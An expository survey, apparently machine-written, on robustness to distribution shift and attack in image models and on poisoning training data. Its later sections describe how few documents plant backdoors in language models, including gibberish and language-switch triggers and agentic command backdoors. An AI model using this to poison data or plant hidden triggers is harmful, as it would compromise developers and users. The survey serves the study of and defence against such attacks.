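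Neural networks are not linear, but for most test pictures the nearest error that Ford and his co-authors could find was at roughly the distance the linear formula predicts. They also used a theorem that applies to any classifier. If the error rate in noise, μ, is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem is about distances from noisy pictures, so it does not prove that clean pictures have errors nearby.

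If the argument is right, improving one kind of robustness should improve the other, and to some extent it did. Adversarial training raised average accuracy on a benchmark of artificial corruptions such as blur and simulated fog, and training on noisy images made small attacks somewhat harder. Several published defences that only hid the gradient did no better on noisy images than an undefended model, so a quick noise test could have revealed the problem.

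The improvement was uneven, however. Adversarial training cut accuracy on images with the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%, and it also reduced accuracy on images with heavy fog. The benefit of training on noise could be very narrow. One model trained this way correctly classified 57% of images with severe noise, but only 10% of the publicly released copies, which differed by JPEG compression that a person would hardly notice.

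Adversarial training tends to protect against changes in fine detail, but it sometimes makes a network less robust to fog and low contrast, which alter broad areas of light and dark. A network can reach 50% accuracy on ImageNet using images that retain only fine detail and look plain grey to a person.

Both failures plausibly occur because a model learns any pattern that predicts the labels in its training data, however superficial. Natural shift and attacks both disrupt some of these patterns, though only an attacker does so on purpose. This shared cause doesn't guarantee that a remedy for one failure will work for the other. Adversarial training may just move the model from one set of superficial patterns to another.

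### Effective and relative robustness

A sign recogniser that improves in snow may just have become better at reading signs in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this difficulty with two models. The first is 80% accurate on the standard test set and 75% accurate on shifted data. The second falls from 90% to 76%, so it is slightly more accurate on the shifted data even though it loses 14 points and the first loses five.

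To separate robustness from general accuracy, they fitted a trend to 78 standard models, all trained on ImageNet without any special attempt at robustness. The trend, written β, gives the accuracy on shifted data that one would expect from a model's standard accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is its accuracy beyond that expectation:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. If the trend predicted 65% for the first model in the example and 76% for the second, their effective robustness would be ten points and zero.

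A developer also needs to know whether a robustness method made the model better in absolute terms. For a model f′ produced by applying the method to f, relative robustness is

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A useful method should make both quantities positive.

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They called a shift natural if it used unmodified photographs and synthetic if someone had altered the images to test robustness, so simulated fog and deliberate attacks both counted as synthetic. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. For the standard models, standard accuracy almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2.

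Robustness to the synthetic shifts was a poor guide to robustness to the natural ones. Across the other models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2's new photographs had a correlation of 0.24 (a perfect correlation would be 1) with robustness to artificial corruptions and almost no correlation (−0.05) with robustness to small attacks.

Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the main thing that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 image classes had 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. Another, trained on 300 million images, had −0.23, so size alone was not enough. When the researchers trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the images, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. They suspected that the variety or quality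 of the labels mattered, but could not isolate the cause.

Adversarially trained models did better on video. For each chosen frame, the researchers recorded a classifier's worst result among the neighbouring frames, which people can barely tell apart. The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other. Among models with the ResNet-50 design, however, the adversarially trained ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than comparable standard models in the first collection, and 0.7 points less accurate in the second.

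Both results can hold because adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, and with it the accuracy that the trend predicts. Suppose a standard model scores 75% on ordinary frames and 60% on the worst ones, and that after adversarial training it scores 60% and 52%. If the trend predicts 45% on the worst frames, the trained model's effective robustness is seven points, but its relative robustness is minus eight because the standard model scored 60% on them. The owner of a camera system would probably prefer the standard model. The video test also uses whichever frame is worst for each classifier, which amounts to a small search for errors. This makes it more like an attack than the other natural shifts are, and may be why adversarial training helped at all.

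Robustness to attack transferred more clearly to ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained model with an added denoising step had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. A painting keeps an object's overall shape but changes its fine texture, so a model that relies less on fine detail may well have an advantage. Across most of the shifts tested in 2020, there was little transfer, with exceptions that depend on what the shift changes.

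### Attack resistance and reliance on backgrounds

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) give a reason adversarial training can do harm. They distinguish core features, which determine the correct label, from spurious features, which only tend to accompany it. In photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, the bird's shape is a core feature and the background is a spurious one.

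They proved their main result for a linear model, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose that a number for shape and a number for background are always equal in the training data. A model that multiplies shape by 1 and ignores background makes the same predictions on that data as one that multiplies each by ½ and adds the results. An attacker with an ℓ₂ budget of ε can shift a linear model's output by up to ε times the square root of the sum of its squared weights, which is ε for the first model and about 0.71ε for the second. Adversarial training therefore favours the model that uses the background, because the attacker has to divide the budget between two features.

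Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change both features by ε at once, which shifts the output by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This is ε for both models, so spreading the weight doesn't help. But if the background number is, say, three times as large as the shape number, a weight of ⅓ on background alone gives the same predictions, and the attacker can shift the output by only ε/3. Relying on a spurious feature can therefore improve robustness to ℓ∞ attacks when the feature's scale is large enough to make it harder to disturb.

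Either way, the model resists small attacks better but relies more on the background, so it will do worse on data where birds don't appear against their usual backgrounds.

To test this on real networks, Moayeri and colleagues examined 20 adversarially trained ResNets, covering two network sizes, two kinds of attack limit (ℓ₂ and ℓ∞) and five attack budgets. In one test, they pasted objects onto backgrounds taken either from pictures of the same class or from pictures chosen at random. A larger drop in accuracy from the first set to the second means the model relies more on background. The drop was 9.7% of first-set accuracy for a standard ResNet-50 and 18.9% for one trained against strong ℓ₂ attacks. Nine of the ten ℓ₂-trained models had a larger drop than the standard models, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones did. In a test with waterbirds and landbirds, the counts were ten for ℓ₂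 and six for ℓ∞.

Artificial noise and blur affect the object and the background together, so the background remains as useful a clue as before. On such corruptions, the adversarially trained models kept about the same share of their ordinary accuracy as standard models did. They kept a smaller share than standard models on ObjectNet, for which workers photographed household objects at home from varied angles and against varied backgrounds. This contrast fits the theory and helps explain why Ford's group found that adversarial training helped on many corruptions. However, comparing shares controls for ordinary accuracy less well than the trend line Taori's group used, because a standard model with low ordinary accuracy may also keep a smaller share on ObjectNet. The tests with pasted backgrounds are more direct evidence.

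A spurious feature can even make a model harder to attack. Moayeri and his co-authors gave CIFAR-10 pictures a slight red or green tint that matched the class most of the time. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the classifier was under attack, as long as the test pictures were tinted the same way. If the tints were later swapped, relying on them would make the classifier less accurate.

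### When the trade-off reverses

Adversarial training does not always increase reliance on spurious features. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) work out when it does in a model with one core feature and one spurious feature. The core feature always agrees with the label, which is either +1 or −1, and the spurious feature agrees with it with probability ζ in the training data. ζ ranges from 0.5, where the spurious feature is useless for predicting the label, to 1, where it predicts the label perfectly. In the test data ζ is 0.5, so the spurious feature is uncorrelated with the label.

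Each feature takes values scattered around a mean of +μ or −μ, with covariance Σ. How easily a classifier can tell the two groups apart depends on the feature's separability:

m = μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

For a feature that is a single number, the separability m is the squared mean divided by the variance. A high m means that the two groups barely overlap. For instance, a background of open sea or dense forest might have a higher m than the shape of a distant bird.

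Full adversarial training is difficult to analyse because the model and the attacks keep changing together, so Wang, Pan and Wang simplify it to two stages. They fit a linear classifier to clean data, use it once to perturb every training example, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They then compare the two classifiers' performance on the balanced test data.

Under both ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ limits, perturbation did harm when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature. Under an ℓ∞ limit, perturbation helped over a broad range of separabilities when the correlation was moderate, and it could also help when the correlation was strong if the core feature was easier to separate. Under an ℓ₂ limit, there was no region where it consistently helped.

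A rough example with invented numbers shows why. Let both features have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and let ζ be 0.75. The spurious feature then points to the correct label three times out of four, so its average signal for that label is 0.75 · 2 − 0.25 · 2 = 1. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from each feature's signal, which is 5% of the core signal and 10% of the spurious one. This tends to push the second classifier to rely more on the core feature. Now let ζ be 0.95 and the spurious mean be 3. The average spurious signal is 2.7, and the same attack removes less than 4% of it but still 5% of the core signal, which tends to push the second classifier to rely more on the spurious feature. An ℓ₂ attack concentrates on whichever feature the first classifier weights most, so it lacks this tendency to reduce the weaker signal by a larger percentage.

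Wang, Pan and Wang found the same pattern when they simulated the two stages and when they used ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the model at every step. But all their experiments used linear classifiers on artificial two-dimensional data. Nobody has a good way to measure the separability of "background" and "bird" in real photographs, so a developer cannot yet use the theory to predict what adversarial training will do to a particular recogniser. The theory does show that the trade-off Moayeri's group found depends on the data as well as the method.

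### Attacks on shifted data

A vandal may also put a sticker on a sign that is already covered in snow. A recogniser that resists such stickers in summer could fail in winter, because it learned that resistance from its training data.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, measured this effect on 706 models, 187 from earlier published work and the rest trained themselves. They attacked the models on 23 kinds of shifted data (eight alternative datasets and 15 artificial corruptions). On ordinary test images, they also tried six attacks that differed from those used in training, for example by allowing larger changes or altering colours. Robustness here means the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly.

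| Training data and attack limit | Average fall in robustness on shifted data | Average fall under unfamiliar attacks | Predicted ceiling on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 points | 18 points | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | 20 points | 42 points | 71% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 points | 22 points | 43% |

Models that were more robust to attack on ordinary test data were generally more robust on shifted data too, but by a smaller margin. The best CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ limit withstood attacks on 70.7% of ordinary test images, against 43.3% for a much weaker one. On shifted data the figures were 44.4% and 25.3%. For most of the data shifts, a straight line relating the two kinds of robustness explained over 90% of the variation between models. It fitted less well for fog, contrast and some types of noise. On ImageNet, a ten-point gain in robustness on ordinary images went with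 a gain of only about one point on images with fog.

The ceilings in the table come from extending these lines to a hypothetical model that resists every attack on ordinary test data. They hold only if the lines stay straight well beyond the best existing models, so they are better read as a warning about current methods than as a limit on future ones. Some methods already do better than the trend. One adversarially trained model ranked 70th on ordinary robustness but third once the researchers included shifted data and unfamiliar attacks, mainly because it resisted the unfamiliar attacks so well.

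Li, Wang and colleagues also tested two leading methods for handling corrupted images. Models trained with these methods were 83.5% and 80.3% accurate on shifted CIFAR-10 data, compared with 64.6% for a standard adversarially trained model. Under attack, even on ordinary test images, they were only 1.0% and 0.1% accurate, compared with 49.4% for the adversarially trained model. Choosing among these models by their accuracy on shifted data would therefore have meant choosing the ones most vulnerable to attack.

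This conflicts less with the geometry of Ford's group than it may seem. In their formula, cutting the error rate in noise from one in a hundred to one in a million only moves the nearest error from 0.23 to about 0.48 away from the clean picture, while a typical noisy picture is 5.54 away. So a model can become extremely reliable in random noise and still be easy to attack.

### Recent image and vision-language models

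Developers now often fine-tune a large pretrained model on a smaller dataset. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked 231 vision transformers through fine-tuning, using seven methods and no adversarial training. On one dataset of everyday objects, accuracy with several of the methods reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under a very weak attack, which could change each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255, rose to about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%.

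To measure robustness to natural shift, the researchers fine-tuned models on pictures in one style and tested them on other styles, such as sketches. Performance on the unfamiliar styles closely tracked ordinary accuracy and did not peak and then decline as robustness to attack did. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of robustness have different mechanisms. The comparison is indirect, since the tests of attacks and style changes used different datasets. Still, a developer who keeps whichever version scores best on ordinary and shifted images may discard an earlier version that was harder to attack.

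Pretraining helps with natural shifts, though less on real-world data than on controlled datasets. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), pretraining raised a ResNet-18's score from 62.4 to 81.5 on controlled datasets but only from 53.9 to 61.6 on real-world ones. Spurious correlations were much harder to overcome than the other shifts, even when several of those were combined. Adversarial training can make this problem worse.

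Vision-language models learn to match images with text and can classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 of them, including OpenAI's widely used CLIP and versions of CLIP that other researchers had adversarially fine-tuned. The fine-tuned versions had accuracy comparable to plain CLIP's on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, the photographs selected because classifiers got them wrong, and 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading words physically attached, both lower than plain CLIP's scores.

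The misleading words are also a simple attack that requires no optimisation, since someone can write "dog" on a label and stick it to another object. So fine-tuning against small pixel changes did not carry over to either a natural shift or a different kind of attack. Heat maps of the regions that most influenced each answer suggested that the fine-tuned models were still sensitive to the text.

SigLIP2, a newer family of vision-language models from Google, did best overall. Jia and colleagues think more varied training data may be the reason, which would agree with the 2020 findings of Taori's group, but they did not test this by changing only the data. The models also differed in design and training method, and the study did not calculate effective robustness. The study is good evidence that adversarial fine-tuning can fail to help with difficult natural images, but weaker evidence about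 why SigLIP2 succeeded.

These experiments cover only natural shift and evasion. Most of the attacks made small changes across a whole image, and none used an optimised printed patch. None of the researchers poisoned a training set or copied a model through its answers, so the results give a car maker no reason to think that a recogniser that copes well with snow will be harder to poison or copy.

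## Training-data poisoning and how much of it is needed

Experiments on language models suggest that an attacker can plant a simple backdoor with a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text is in the training data. In one large study, a few hundred were enough. The share of poisoned data matters much more for attacks meant to degrade a model's general quality.

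### A problem with two levels

A data poisoner never sets the model's parameters directly. The attacker chooses some training data, the developer trains on them in the usual way, and the attack succeeds or fails according to how the finished model behaves. Let D be the clean data, D_p the attacker's contribution, L the training loss and S the attacker's score. The attacker's problem is then

max over D_p of S(θ\*), where θ\* minimises L(θ; D and D_p together)

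The developer solves the inner problem and the attacker solves the outer one. In evasion the parameters are fixed, so an attacker can test a candidate image by running the model once. A poisoner would have to train a model on a candidate dataset to test it exactly, so attackers approximate. They can train a small surrogate model, as TextCloak does to score its rewrites, or write examples that would have the same effect under almost any training method.

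*Diversity Matters* (2026) uses a typical threat model, in which the attacker is given a public dataset of N images and can alter a fraction r of them. If r is 0.1%, the attacker can alter 50 images out of 50,000. The attacker picks images outside a chosen target class, adds a trigger to each and changes their labels to the target class. The developer then trains a model on the dataset, using a method that the attacker neither knows nor influences. The attack succeeds if the model assigns the target label to other images with the trigger and stays about as accurate as usual on images without it.

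### What the attacker may want

The least targeted poisoning attacks, called availability attacks, aim to make the model less accurate overall. Flipping the labels of many training images does this, so S is the model's error on ordinary inputs. The developer will probably notice the attack on the test set.

A more selective attacker targets a single input. They might, for example, want a face-recognition system to misidentify one photograph already on file. The attacker doesn't have to alter that photograph when the system is in use, and a test set is unlikely to reveal the attack because one wrong answer hardly affects average accuracy.

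A backdoor plants a rule rather than a single mistake. The survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, lists triggers ranging from faint visual patterns to particular words, sentences and writing styles. S now has two parts because the attacker wants the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and normal behaviour when it is absent.

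Poisoned examples also differ in how suspicious they look. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" is a dirty-label example, which a person checking the data could catch. In a clean-label attack, every label looks correct. Suppose the attacker wants the recogniser to misread one photograph of a stop sign. They slightly alter a correctly labelled photograph of a speed limit sign so that the features the network computes from it resemble those of the stop sign. Training on the altered photograph teaches the network to associate those features with the label "speed limit". A clean-label attack can target a single input, as here, or plant a backdoor.

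In 2012, Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov published a poisoning attack on support vector machines, a type of classifier widely used before deep neural networks. *BadNets*, by Gu and colleagues, introduced backdoors in 2017, and *Poison Frogs*, by Shafahi and colleagues, described clean-label attacks on neural networks in 2018. In 2023, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* extended poisoning to language models trained to follow instructions, using about a hundred poisoned examples.

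### The contamination formula

Statisticians have long described a partly corrupted dataset as a mixture. If P is the clean distribution, Q the distribution of the bad data and ε their share, the training distribution is

P_ε = (1 − ε) · P + ε · Q

Suppose tired annotators mislabel 1% of road-sign images. Then ε is 0.01, and Q describes their mistakes. If an attacker instead mislabels 1% of the images and adds a yellow square to each of them, ε and the formula are the same. But the attacker chooses Q to make S as large as possible, while nobody chose the annotators' mistakes for their effect on the model. Snow and a malicious sticker differ in the same way, but they affect the model's inputs rather than its training data.

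It follows that ε alone says little about the harm. The annotators' errors are scattered among similar images with correct labels, which mostly outvote them. The yellow square is different, because hardly any clean image contains one. If t stands for the trigger and every poisoned image contains it, the share of poison among all training images with the trigger is

ε / [ (1 − ε) · P(t) + ε ]

If one clean image in ten million happens to contain such a square, poison makes up 99.999% of the images with a square when ε is 1%, and still 99% when ε is 0.001%. Adding clean data therefore dilutes the poison in the dataset as a whole but barely changes its share of the images that contain the trigger.

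### The 250-document experiment

Until recently, most experiments on poisoning pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, often 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so this assumption implies that larger models are harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this implication in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

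They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount. To separate the effect of dataset size from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. They poisoned each of the eight combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 or 500 documents scattered at random, and repeated every run with three random seeds, giving 72 models.

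The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then a few hundred randomly chosen tokens. The researchers tested each model on 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, so a perplexity of 50 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The attack counted as successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50.

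The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, and failed at every size with 100. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the smallest. If success had depended on the percentage, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents to match the smallest model's share. Supplying 0.1% of the largest model's training data would have taken about 155,000.

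The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in each run. In the charts in Anthropic's account of the study, perplexity begins to climb after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, and after about 150 to 250 in the smallest model. The larger models may therefore have needed slightly fewer documents.

### Language switching and fine-tuning

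Gibberish is easy to teach because the model only has to stop making sense, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an openly released family of language models, from the halfway point and varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%. Runs that had received the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, even though those with lower poisoning rates had also processed far more clean text.

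The attack needed more poisoned examples when they filled a large part of each training batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate parameter updates on poisoned data, and that packing many examples into one update therefore wastes some of them. The timing of the poisoning within pretraining mattered less. With the learning rate (the size of each update) held constant, four fully poisoned batches gave a high success rate whether the model had previously trained on 35,000 batches or 142,000.

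They found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. An equation they fitted to the results implies that the number needed for an 80% success rate rises only from about 30 to about 34. Many other equations would fit the same points, so this is only a rough estimate of how weakly the number depends on dataset size.

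They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The number needed still depended on the training settings. On the smallest dataset, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number from 20 to 90, so a count measured under one set of training settings can't be treated as a safe limit for another.

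Training on clean data after the poison weakened the backdoors. Once the German trigger was working almost every time in Pythia, the researchers continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the success rate slowly fell. Backdoors that started equally strong faded at different speeds. In the Llama experiments, 100,000 clean examples after the poison reduced the success rate to nearly zero. The near-constant count of poisoned examples therefore applies when they are mixed through the training data, not when a long run of clean data follows them.

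### Why the count may matter more than the percentage

One explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the larger volume of clean text. Independent evidence supports this. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* reports that, with 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters had more than twice the misclassification rate of one with 770 million. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models generally learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster, although Google's Gemma-2 family may be an exception.

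But this cannot be the whole explanation, because in the Llama and GPT-3.5 experiments the model stayed the same while the clean data grew a hundredfold, and the number of poisoned examples needed still barely changed. The trigger's rarity fits these results better, since clean text that never contains the trigger does little to make the model unlearn what follows it.

If that is right, poison without a trigger should require more examples, because it has to compete with clean data on every input. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) compared the two cases on Qwen3-8B, an open language model that was poisoned and then trained with reinforcement learning. The behaviour took hold with 40 to 45 poisoned examples when it depended on a trigger, but needed about 3,000 to reach a similar level on all prompts. The researchers likewise suggest that the untriggered attack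 needs more examples because it must overcome the model's usual behaviour on every input.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied poison that entered through public discussions and favoured one answer over another, without a backdoor. Its effect also grew with the share of poisoned tokens. A small model's preference for the favoured answer rose by 3.0 percentage points when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%.

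The percentage of poisoned data also matters in a theoretical analysis of image backdoors, though less than in older theory. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses how strong a trigger must be when the attacker poisons a fraction π of one class. The trigger's strength, α, is how far it moves an image from its original. In a linear classifier, the poison tilts the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. Adding the trigger to an image moves it a distance α in that direction, so its score changes in proportion to πα². To keep the attack equally successful as π shrinks, α must grow as π^(−1/2).

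Neural networks also learn new features from their data. Seddik and Seddik model this with a single artificial neuron that can square its input. The poison turns the neuron into a detector for the trigger. Its effect grows as πα⁴, so the required trigger strength α grows only as π^(−1/4) as the poisoned fraction π shrinks. With a hundredth of the poison, the linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong, while the neuron needs one about 3.2 times as strong. In experiments on three standard image collections, networks that learn features could likewise be backdoored with weaker triggers.

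In the experiments by Souly's group, the poisoned share of the training data fell about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest. To compensate, the trigger would have to be 4.7 times as strong under the linear theory and 2.2 times as strong under the feature-learning theory. The feature-learning prediction is closer to the experimental result, in which a constant number of poisoned documents was enough, but doesn't match it. The theory also treats the training set as infinite, so it contains no document count and can't explain why 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not.

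### When clean data strengthen the poison

Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026) instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of them, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists that an uninstructed copy had written for other users. The new model replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

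Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so longer training was not the reason. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest at 30% poison, when 58.7% of answers were in German, and absent when the dataset contained no poison or only poison.

Their explanation is that the model learns from the clean lists what to associate with German. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so either could account for the trait. Training tends to produce small weights, which favours the feature with the larger value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the task has a value of 3, the name has a value of 1, and their weighted sum has to be 1. The smallest weights that work are 0.3 and 0.1, so the task contributes 0.9 and the name 0.1. A question about something else that mentions Michael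 then scores only 0.1. In the clean lists, the task appears without the name and the required sum is 0, so adding them forces the weight on the task towards 0 and the weight on the name towards 1.

The effect also occurs without this odd way of passing on a trait. Clarke and colleagues trained a small handwritten-digit classifier on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, plus 500 images of 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the label 7. The classifier labelled 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data, that share rose to 60.5%.

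These experiments measure whether a trigger carries over to tasks absent from the poisoned examples, a harder test than the one Souly's group used. The clean data also had to resemble the poison in task and format, and even a large clean set could not make up for too few poisoned examples. Still, the results show that the percentage of poison does not by itself determine its effect. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a model only on that batch may therefore find nothing wrong.

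### Harder behaviours and more complicated triggers

Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors with little potential for harm, in models of at most 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The study also did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a product.

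A harder behaviour seems to need far more poison, at least in small models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to get a model that operates a computer to run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger. They pretrained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens and, in the main experiments, poisoned 0.1% of them, or about 100 million tokens. That is more than 200 times as much poison as Souly's group used for its 250-document attack, yet the final success rate for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was only 13.1%. The comparison is rough because this backdoor also had to survive later training.

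With the same share of poison, the final success rate was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 92.7% for one with 4 billion. A prompt counted as a success if the model issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. This measure suits an attacker who can try many times, but it gives higher rates than a single attempt would. The largest model still occasionally issued the command when only 0.0005% of the tokens were poisoned, which is about 500,000 tokens and not much more than the 420,000 in Souly's experiment. Because every model had the same amount of data, these results cannot show whether success depends on the amount of poison or its share of the data, but they suggest that larger models are easier to poison with the same material.

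The result also depends on the trigger. The 92.7% was for a folder path containing a particular company's name, which would appear on the victim's computer without the attacker putting it there. A string of ten rare characters achieved only 10.5% on a model of the same size. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes triggers that work only if several strings all appear in the input. With nine required strings, some training runs failed to learn the rule from 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed.

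The count of 250 therefore comes from one behaviour and one trigger. Adding clean data does little to raise the count, and that observation generalises better.

### General degradation and the poison rate

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has no rare trigger to hide behind. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how this kind of damage grows with ε. They pretrained language models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text containing different shares of poison. For each they trained a clean twin with the same design, amount of text and training schedule. The poison consisted of short chats in which a trigger led to gibberish or a switch into French. But the researchers ignored the trigger when scoring the models and measured only perplexity on clean text:

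Δ(ε) = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean twin) − 1

The damage approximately followed a power law, Δ(ε) ≈ C · ε^a, with a non-integer exponent a. Both C and a changed with model size and during training.

A fractional exponent is surprising, because a smooth model predicts exactly 2. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training on the mixture minimises (1 − ε) · L_P(θ) + ε · L_Q(θ), where L_P is the loss on clean data and L_Q the loss on poison. With no poison, the minimum is at some θ₀.
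2. A little poison moves the minimum to about θ₀ − ε · H⁻¹g. Here g is the gradient of L_Q at θ₀, and H is the curvature of L_P there. The parameters therefore shift in proportion to ε.
3. The clean loss is flat at θ₀, because θ₀ is its lowest point. Moving a small distance δ away raises it in proportion to δ².
4. The damage is therefore proportional to ε².

Estimating an average is the simplest case. If the clean numbers average 0, the poisoned ones average 10, and a fraction ε of the data is poisoned, the estimate is 10ε and its squared error is 100ε². With 1% poison the error is 0.01, and with 2% it is 0.04. Halder and colleagues prove that the error also grows with the square of ε for any loss smooth enough to be written as a power series, near a well-defined minimum, so a fractional exponent means some part of the set-up is not smooth.

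Their candidate is heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are rare but not negligible. Suppose that the probability of a value above u falls as u^(−q), and that the learner protects itself by clipping every value at a limit τ. Clipping discards part of the genuine signal, which causes an error proportional to τ^(−(q−1)). Raising the limit reduces this error, but it also lets each poisoned value pull harder, which adds an error proportional to ετ. The two are in balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/q). The damage, which is the square of the remaining error, is then proportional to

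ε^(2 − 2/q)

The exponent is 1.5 for q = 4 and 1 for q = 2, and it approaches 2 only as the tail becomes very thin. Smoothness fails because the best clipping limit grows without bound as ε approaches zero.

This calculation assumes plenty of data for every parameter. If each parameter depends on only a few examples, one poisoned example can overwhelm the clean ones, and the exponent a becomes q/(q + 2), or 0.5 for q = 2. The exponent determines how much cleaning a dataset helps. Removing 99% of the poison cuts the damage by a factor of 10,000 if a is 2, 100 if a is 1, and only 10 if a is 0.5.

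Applying this to language models requires further assumptions. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like the clipping limit, because training quickly fits the directions in which the loss curves steeply but fits the flatter ones only partly. They found the required heavy tail in the curvature of one model with 168 million parameters. More simply, a model whose training stops early has not reached the minimum of the clean loss, so the third step of the argument fails and damage can grow in direct proportion to ε rather than with exponent 2.

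The gibberish in these experiments was not selected for its effect on clean perplexity, so the measured curve describes accidental contamination about as well as it describes an attack. In the solvable model, by contrast, the poisoned values grow with the clipping limit, as they would if an attacker knew the limit and made the values as large as it allowed. An attacker who searched for the most damaging text might do more harm to a real language model at the same ε, but the experiments did not test this.

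A model can have a strong backdoor without noticeable damage to its general performance. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. A developer who monitored only performance on clean data would have had no reason to suspect the poisoned models.

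## Whether poison reaches the model and whether it can be removed

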